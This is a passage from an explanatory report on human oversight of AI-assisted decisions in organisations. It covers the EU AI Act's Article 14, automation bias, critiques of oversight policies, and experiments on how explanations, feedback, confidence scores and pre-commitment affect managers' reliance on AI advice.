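Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk uses include some in employment, such as hiring. Most of the pricing and stock-control software described earlier probably falls outside this category.

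Under the Act's main duties, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, and "remain aware" that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act calls this tendency *automation bias*. Each duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

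Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act mentions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. In the Polish case, for example, a supplier could warn advisers about overreliance but couldn't control their caseloads or their managers. Making people aware of the bias also seems to be a weak remedy. In research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed in 2010, automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output.

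Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act's timetable, partly because the technical standards that providers need in order to comply were late. For high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the December 2027 date covers employment, while the date for AI safety components that fall under the EU's sectoral safety laws is 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, according to *Article 14*, an online copy of the text.

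### Can oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasised that people must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

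The first is that people can't do the checking these policies ask of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they often accept its bad advice and reject its good advice. The usual remedies, such as explanations, can make this worse. In a 2021 experiment, which the EDPS also describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when they got wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations.

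The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that officials and the public become more willing to accept an algorithm they would otherwise reject, because the rules promise a human check. If the algorithm then does harm, its owners can blame whoever was supposed to check it. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

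Green's other main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in question because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning leaves no purpose for the score, which can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

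The evidence on overrides is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected many of their algorithm's errors, and the car-parts buyers discussed earlier raised profit when they overruled software on new products. These people often had information that the algorithm lacked, unlike someone who has only the algorithm's output and a general instruction to be careful.

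Another reply is that oversight can be designed better. Green himself thinks some improvement is likely, for example if people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, regards human oversight as a fundamental safeguard but argues that the EU's data protection law and the AI Act do not adequately address its quality.

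Johann Laux, whose 2023 proposal the EDPS summarises, accepts that reviewers may be careless or biased and tries to design institutions around that assumption, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate reviewers, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of oversight tests. The people affected could go to court. Laux doesn't think this would make AI risk-free, and the EDPS notes that it may fail where an organisation's own norms are biased.

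Green answers that even perfect checking would not make an unjust system acceptable, and could make the system harder to oppose. This is a serious concern for police facial recognition, where critics object to the surveillance as well as the errors. It matters less for a company's sales forecasts, where the main question is whether they are accurate.

The two sides disagree less about what to do before adopting a system. Green wants public agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. Agencies would test this first on lay people, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the practitioners who will use the algorithm. A public or democratically accountable body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the system afterwards. A company has no such body to approve its plan, but it could easily run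 the experiments. If recruiters with a hiring tool decide no better than the tool does alone, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

### Being judged on outcomes, on process or only for deviating

Companies are often unclear about who answers for a decision made with AI. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. 37 percent of them said AI had confused who owns a decision, and 45 percent believed that their people used AI output without checking it. The 45 percent figure reflects beliefs about other people's behaviour, so the true share could be higher or lower.

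What a company holds people accountable for also matters. A manager might have to accept or reject a yes-or-no recommendation that she thinks has a probability *q* of being wrong. She loses 2 points if she decides wrongly, because she cares about the result, and another 10 if her company blames her for the mistake.

If the company judges her on the outcome, a mistake costs 12 points whether or not she followed the AI. She should overrule it whenever *q* is above 50 percent. If the company blames her only for mistakes she makes by deviating, following the AI costs her 2*q* on average and overruling it costs 12(1 − *q*). She is better off overruling it only if:

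*q* > 12 ÷ 14 ≈ 86%

If each override also requires paperwork that loses her 1 point, the threshold rises to 93 percent. A manager who is 80 percent sure the AI is wrong will then follow it anyway. Polish advisers were in roughly this position when their local managers discouraged changes.

The experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of blame for deviating, the study by Aschauer and colleagues discussed earlier, only partly supports this argument. Managers who had to justify a bad forecast only if they had changed it seemed to defer more to a human expert but not to an AI, perhaps because an AI is a weaker excuse. In Poland, by contrast, the employer had made the algorithm's answer the official one, which probably made it much safer to follow.

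Judging people on outcomes gives them a reason to look for mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiment, people rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they were given a bonus and immediate feedback, but the two weren't tested separately, so we can't tell how much the bonus contributed. In the experiment with accounting students mentioned earlier, greater accountability didn't significantly change how much they trusted an AI expert. Outcomes can also depend on luck, so a manager who sensibly rejects a bad forecast may still lose money that month. If her company judges her on that alone, she may stop rejecting bad forecasts.

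A company that judges the process asks whether the manager examined the evidence, regardless of whom she agreed with, so it doesn't penalise her for deviating or for bad luck. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues predict, from theory rather than experiments, that managers will keep their judgement better in workplaces where they have to justify their decisions. The danger is that people learn to write convincing reasons without doing the checking, which is easier now that a language model can write the reasons for them.

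Some safeguards that sound like process accountability penalise only people who depart from the AI's recommendation. Green notes that Allegheny County required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and lists this among the practices researchers should evaluate. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of explanation, people will probably disagree less often, including when they are right. A fairer rule would require reasons for a random sample of all decisions. The EDPS checklist moves in this direction by recommending that auditors sample different types of outcome as well as analyse overrides.

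### Control by the user or by somebody else

Companies can also give people more control over the AI or have a colleague check it first. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) tested how these arrangements affect the weight people give to AI advice. Their 181 participants played a team leader rating how well three applicants fitted a job. They gave a first rating, saw a recommendation and then gave a final rating. The recommendations were scripted, but participants thought they came from a real system called TalentMatchPro.

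| Group | What participants could do or were told | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Low control | They simply received the AI's recommendation | 0.06 |
| Direct control | They could set the AI's priorities, such as work experience | 0.30 |
| Colleague using AI | The recommendation came from a colleague who had used the AI | 0.25 |
| Colleague's verification | An experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations | 0.33 |

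If a participant first gave an applicant 60 and the AI gave 80, these averages imply a final rating of about 61 in the low-control group and 67 in the verification group. This was the only statistically significant difference after Zysk and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference between the direct-control and low-control groups came close to significance (p = 0.023, against a corrected threshold of 0.0125), and the direct-control group's average was almost the same as the verification group's. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a colleague's check has more influence than control by the user.

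The evidence is also fairly weak. Each group had only 44 to 47 people, each participant rated only three applicants, and nothing indicates that the participants were managers. The paper describes a sample of 181, but its main statistical test, as printed, implies 187, so either the test or the sample description contains an error.

Zysk and colleagues present greater use of the AI's advice as a benefit, but it is a benefit only if the advice is good, and neither form of control in the experiment improved the advice. The priorities that participants set had no effect on the recommendations, and the colleague who had supposedly verified them did not exist. A real company could accidentally produce the same effect by giving managers settings that change little or a colleague who approves everything. Its managers would then rely more on an AI that was no more accurate.

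This is a problem for the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. The EDPS recommends it and distinguishes two versions. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In the other, both people judge the case without knowing each other's decision.

Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60 percent of an AI's mistakes and misses 40 percent. If two such reviewers miss mistakes independently of each other, only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent get past both. But if the first relaxes because a colleague will check her work, she may catch only 40 percent. The second, reassured that somebody has already looked, may catch only 20 percent of what remains. Together they miss 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent, more than the 40 percent that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

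Article 14 requires a second check for systems that identify people biometrically, for example by their faces. According to the text on the website of DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

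## What brings managers' trust into line with how good the AI is?

The best-supported method is quick feedback on whether the AI was right, which is also what managers are least likely to get. Explanations, adjustable outputs and warnings about uncertainty often change how much people follow an AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad. For strategic decisions and others where nobody can check the answer in time, a 2026 proposal suggests testing how much the AI's recommendation changes when the question is changed.

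### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

If a manager's reliance were perfectly appropriate, she and the AI together would be right more often than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to test this. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls beating the person alone *augmentation* and beating both *synergy*.

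On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses were in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

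Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers that AI agents found and coded. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also allowed a comparison with AI alone, and in those, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

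This benchmark is slightly unfair, because picking whichever side scored higher in an experiment favours the luckier one. But if both sides were equally good and each average came from 50 people, luck would add only about 0.08 standard deviations to the benchmark. A bigger worry is that the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people gain 16 to 24 percentage points when they work with AI rather than alone. The paper calls this synergy, but a software vendor could truthfully advertise such a gain even if its tool would do better without managers changing its answers.

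### Explanations

An explanation should help a manager notice when an AI's recommendation is based on a bad reason. If an AI values a car highly because of its brand, a manager who can see this may realise that the AI has given too little weight to the car's 200,000 miles.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested this with 200 online participants. Each participant judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had affected the AI's answer. The AI was normally 98 percent accurate, but the researchers altered its input data so that it was wrong half the time. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

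The researchers counted harmful switches, in which someone gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and helpful switches in the other direction. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and perceived transparency was linked to harmful switches in three ways (in standard deviations):

- Directly, among people with equal trust who held the AI equally responsible: −0.26
- Through greater trust in the AI's competence: 0.80 × 0.27 ≈ 0.21
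- Through seeing the AI as more responsible for the result: 0.66 × 0.33 ≈ 0.22

These add up to about 0.17, so people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches overall. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people scrutinise advice but also make them defer to it.

The evidence that perceived transparency helps is weak. Perceived transparency and trust correlated at 0.77, and a statistical model can easily give opposite signs to two measures that are so closely related. Without the adjustment for trust and responsibility, perceived transparency was associated with more harmful switches.

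The explanations themselves also had little effect. The published correlations imply about 1.1 harmful switches per person with explanations and 0.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Helpful switches averaged about 0.6 in both groups. So there is no sign that explanations improved appropriate reliance, although few managers would keep using an AI that is right half the time.

Explanations from language models have a similar problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself. This suggests that explanations help when they contain something a manager can check. However, a source can also mislead a manager, as seems to have happened to the physicians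 Chanda and colleagues studied.

Showing people selected parts of an AI's analysis may work better than showing them all of it. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), an algorithm decided how to present a language model's analysis of each case. On a task predicting people's incomes, participants who saw the analysis this way were more accurate than those who saw it in other ways, but they rejected correct recommendations about as often.

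### Feedback and experience

If a manager finds out after each recommendation whether it was right, she can learn how much to rely on the AI and perhaps where it fails. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether such feedback teaches people how much to rely on an AI. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer. The researchers varied whether the model had been right in the earlier conversations and whether participants learned the correct answers.

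| Share of people the model persuaded | Model with a record of being right | Model with a record of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

In the experiment, people learned to tell the good model from the bad one within a few conversations if they got feedback, but could not do so without it. The experiment did not test the harder task of learning which advice to reject from a model that is usually right.

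Feedback may also determine whether explanations help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave any participants feedback on outcomes. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though the 95 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. A manager who sees why the AI rejected a supplier, and later hears that the supplier went bankrupt, can learn which of the AI's reasons to take seriously. None of the papers assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

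Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, followed people for longer as they worked with an AI that rated companies' credit more accurately than they did. An earlier report on the project, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022), describes two experiments with 257 business students in South Korea. The students rated 30 companies on a 20-point scale in three sessions over about two months. For each company, they gave a rating, saw the AI's rating and decided whether to change their own.

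Some students worked with an AI that used only past credit data. Others had one that also learned from their own estimates, on the theory that people accept advice more readily from a system whose judgements resemble theirs. But such an AI can also learn their mistakes. If a manager rates every exporter two points too high, an AI trained partly on her ratings will tend to do the same, and its agreement will look like confirmation. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' own summary from the Journal of Management Studies, doesn't compare results for the two AIs, so the project provides more evidence about the effect of experience than about the effect of resemblance.

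As the students gained experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's and their accuracy improved. They still gave a lot of weight to their own first estimates. In the 2022 report, they accepted the AI's advice in about a third of cases (2,520 of 7,710). When they accepted it, they moved a smaller share of the way toward the AI's rating if it was far from their own.

The AI was more accurate than the students, so moving toward its advice usually helped. The improvement shows that students learned to agree with the AI more, but not that they learned when to reject its advice. The feedback in 2022 would have made that hard to learn, because students saw only their overall performance for each session of ten companies, not which ratings were wrong.

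Better performance with AI may also raise trust without changing reliance. In an experiment reported in *The Influences of AI Locus of Causality and Trust in AI*, Lee, Cho and Woo (2026) found that people's performance affected how much they trusted the AI, but their trust did not predict whether they later took its advice. People who thought the AI had more influence on their results took more of its advice.

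### Why feedback often fails at work

Managers often see results only for the options they chose. Suppose an AI recommends 100 of 400 applicants, the company hires those 100, and 80 do well. Another 90 of the 300 rejected applicants would have done well. In the company's records, the AI looks 80 percent accurate, but it has missed 90 of the 170 good applicants. If it rejects everyone who is changing careers, the manager won't find out that it judges them badly, however many years she uses it.

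The company could fix this by interviewing a small random sample of the rejected applicants and hiring some of them. The drawback is that most of them will be worse than the people the AI recommended. The car-parts retailer and Zalando did something similar when they ignored a random share of overrides.

Delayed feedback is harder to fix. If the company hires 20 people a year and needs a year to judge each one, it would take about 150 hires, or more than seven years, to tell reliably whether the AI's recommendations are right 80 percent of the time or 70 percent. The company will probably have replaced the AI by then. A hire's results also depend on other things, such as whether a new salesperson got a good territory.

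Managers may overreact to results that arrive one at a time. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), feedback tended to make people rely on an AI's predictions more over time, but less after a bad experience. If an AI is right 80 percent of the time, there is a 4 percent chance that any two consecutive recommendations will both be wrong, so a manager who gives up on it after two misses in a row would soon abandon a good system. A running score over many decisions would be a better guide, especially next to a benchmark. Zara's franchise managers followed the company's software more once they could compare their results with the previous year's.

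### Letting managers adjust the output

In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. If the algorithm forecasts better than the manager, using it more improves her forecasts, and a tight limit on her changes prevents her from making them much worse. But the same limit prevents her from fully correcting a large mistake by the algorithm. If it forecasts sales of 100 units and she knows about an order that will raise them to 140, a 10-unit limit lets her raise the forecast only to 110.

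Later tests suggest that giving people control over an AI can make them agree with it more, whether or not it improves the decision. In the hiring experiment by Zysk and colleagues, people who could set the AI's priorities seemed to give its advice more weight, even though their settings did nothing. By contrast, at the spare-parts chain studied by Kesavan and colleagues, merchants' changes to sales forecasts raised profit. A company can also block the changes to the AI's output that look worst and let managers make the rest, as Zalando did in its experiments.

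### Stated confidence

When an AI reports 95 percent confidence in one forecast and 55 percent in another, a manager has reason to examine the second more closely, provided that the percentages are accurate. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence levels got better at following its correct outputs and rejecting its incorrect ones. People who saw visual explanations or displays of the AI's performance found it difficult to reject incorrect outputs.

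Tests with language models have been less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of low-confidence words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

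It is easy to see how both can happen. Take 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a manager who follows 90 percent of them whether they are right or not. A warning makes her more cautious about everything, so she now follows 70 percent:

| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 18 | 8 | 74 |
| With the warning | 14 | 24 | 62 |

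The company could report that the warning reduced overreliance by more than a fifth, but the manager's decisions got worse. A warning improves her decisions only if it makes her more cautious about wrong recommendations than about right ones.

A confidence score can't bring trust into line with how good the AI is when the AI is confidently wrong, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if a rule had used the AI's probabilities to choose between its answer and the person's. The rule was more accurate than any arrangement in which people made the choice themselves. However, the researchers applied it to answers they had already collected, so it still needs a test with new participants.

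An AI can also withhold advice when it is unsure. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes withheld it, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own opinions. Those who felt less expert tended to accept less of it than when the AI advised on every decision.

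The researchers chose the silences at random, so the silences were unrelated to the AI's uncertainty. The advice was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement in this experiment. If some of the advice had been bad, people who considered themselves experts might have accepted more of that too.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A manager who writes down her own decision before seeing the AI's can compare the two, so she will notice any disagreement before she adopts its answer. Researchers call this kind of measure *cognitive forcing*. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), found that such measures can reduce overreliance.

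Forming their own answer first does little to protect people from an AI's mistakes if they are unsure of that answer. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, everyone answered before talking to the language model. Of 24 people who had the right answer and then met a model with a perfect record arguing for the wrong one, 23 changed their minds. The researchers chose the questions these people felt least sure about. People who were more confident at the start were harder to persuade.

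The credit-rating students had the opposite problem, because their first estimates kept them from taking better advice. So deciding before seeing the AI's answer probably helps managers who follow the AI too readily, but may hurt those who already trust their own judgement too much. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so we can't tell how large these effects are.

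For a company, the more dependable benefit may be the record of managers' first decisions. The company can use it to check whether managers changed their decisions when they should have, as Schemmer and colleagues' method does in experiments.

### Decisions with no checkable answer

None of these records helps much with a decision such as whether to enter a new country, because the company makes it once, waits years for the result, and never learns how the alternative would have gone. For such decisions, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging the basis for a language model's recommendation instead of its accuracy. They define *epistemic warrant* as the range of circumstances in which a recommendation has support, and estimate it by asking the model many versions of the same question.

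Suppose a manager asks whether a software company should enter Germany through a local partner or its own office, and the model recommends a partner. There are four levels of test:

| Test | Example | Result if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask it ten more times | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
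| Make it narrower | Ask about a company that sells only to hospitals | Conditional warrant |
| Make it broader or ask about a related case | Ask about entering Europe, or Austria | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that survives all four is well supported. If it changes only for companies that sell to hospitals, the manager knows to check whether hers is one of them, which she couldn't have learned from a confidence score of 80 percent.

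Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on 100 everyday and professional choices with seven language models. Recommendations tended to have stronger warrant on choices where people agreed more, and this relationship was statistically significant for six of the seven models. They also tested the method on 40 questions that experts had sorted by warrant in advance, and its ratings rose in the expected order for five of six models.

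The method is strict because a single changed answer lowers the rating. A model that gives the same answer 95 percent of the time has only a 60 percent chance of giving it ten times in a row, so the rating depends partly on how many times someone asks. It also depends on the model. More seriously, a model can be consistent and wrong, and agreement among people doesn't rule this out, because they may share its mistake. Vardi and Sedoc validated the ratings but didn't test whether managers who see them make better decisions.

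A manager can also check the assumptions behind a strategy well before she learns whether it worked. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) recommends near-term checks of assumptions and evidence, and warns against checking only that a recommendation sounds plausible. If the case for a German partner depends on German hospitals taking six months to approve a purchase, she can phone a few of them this week to check.
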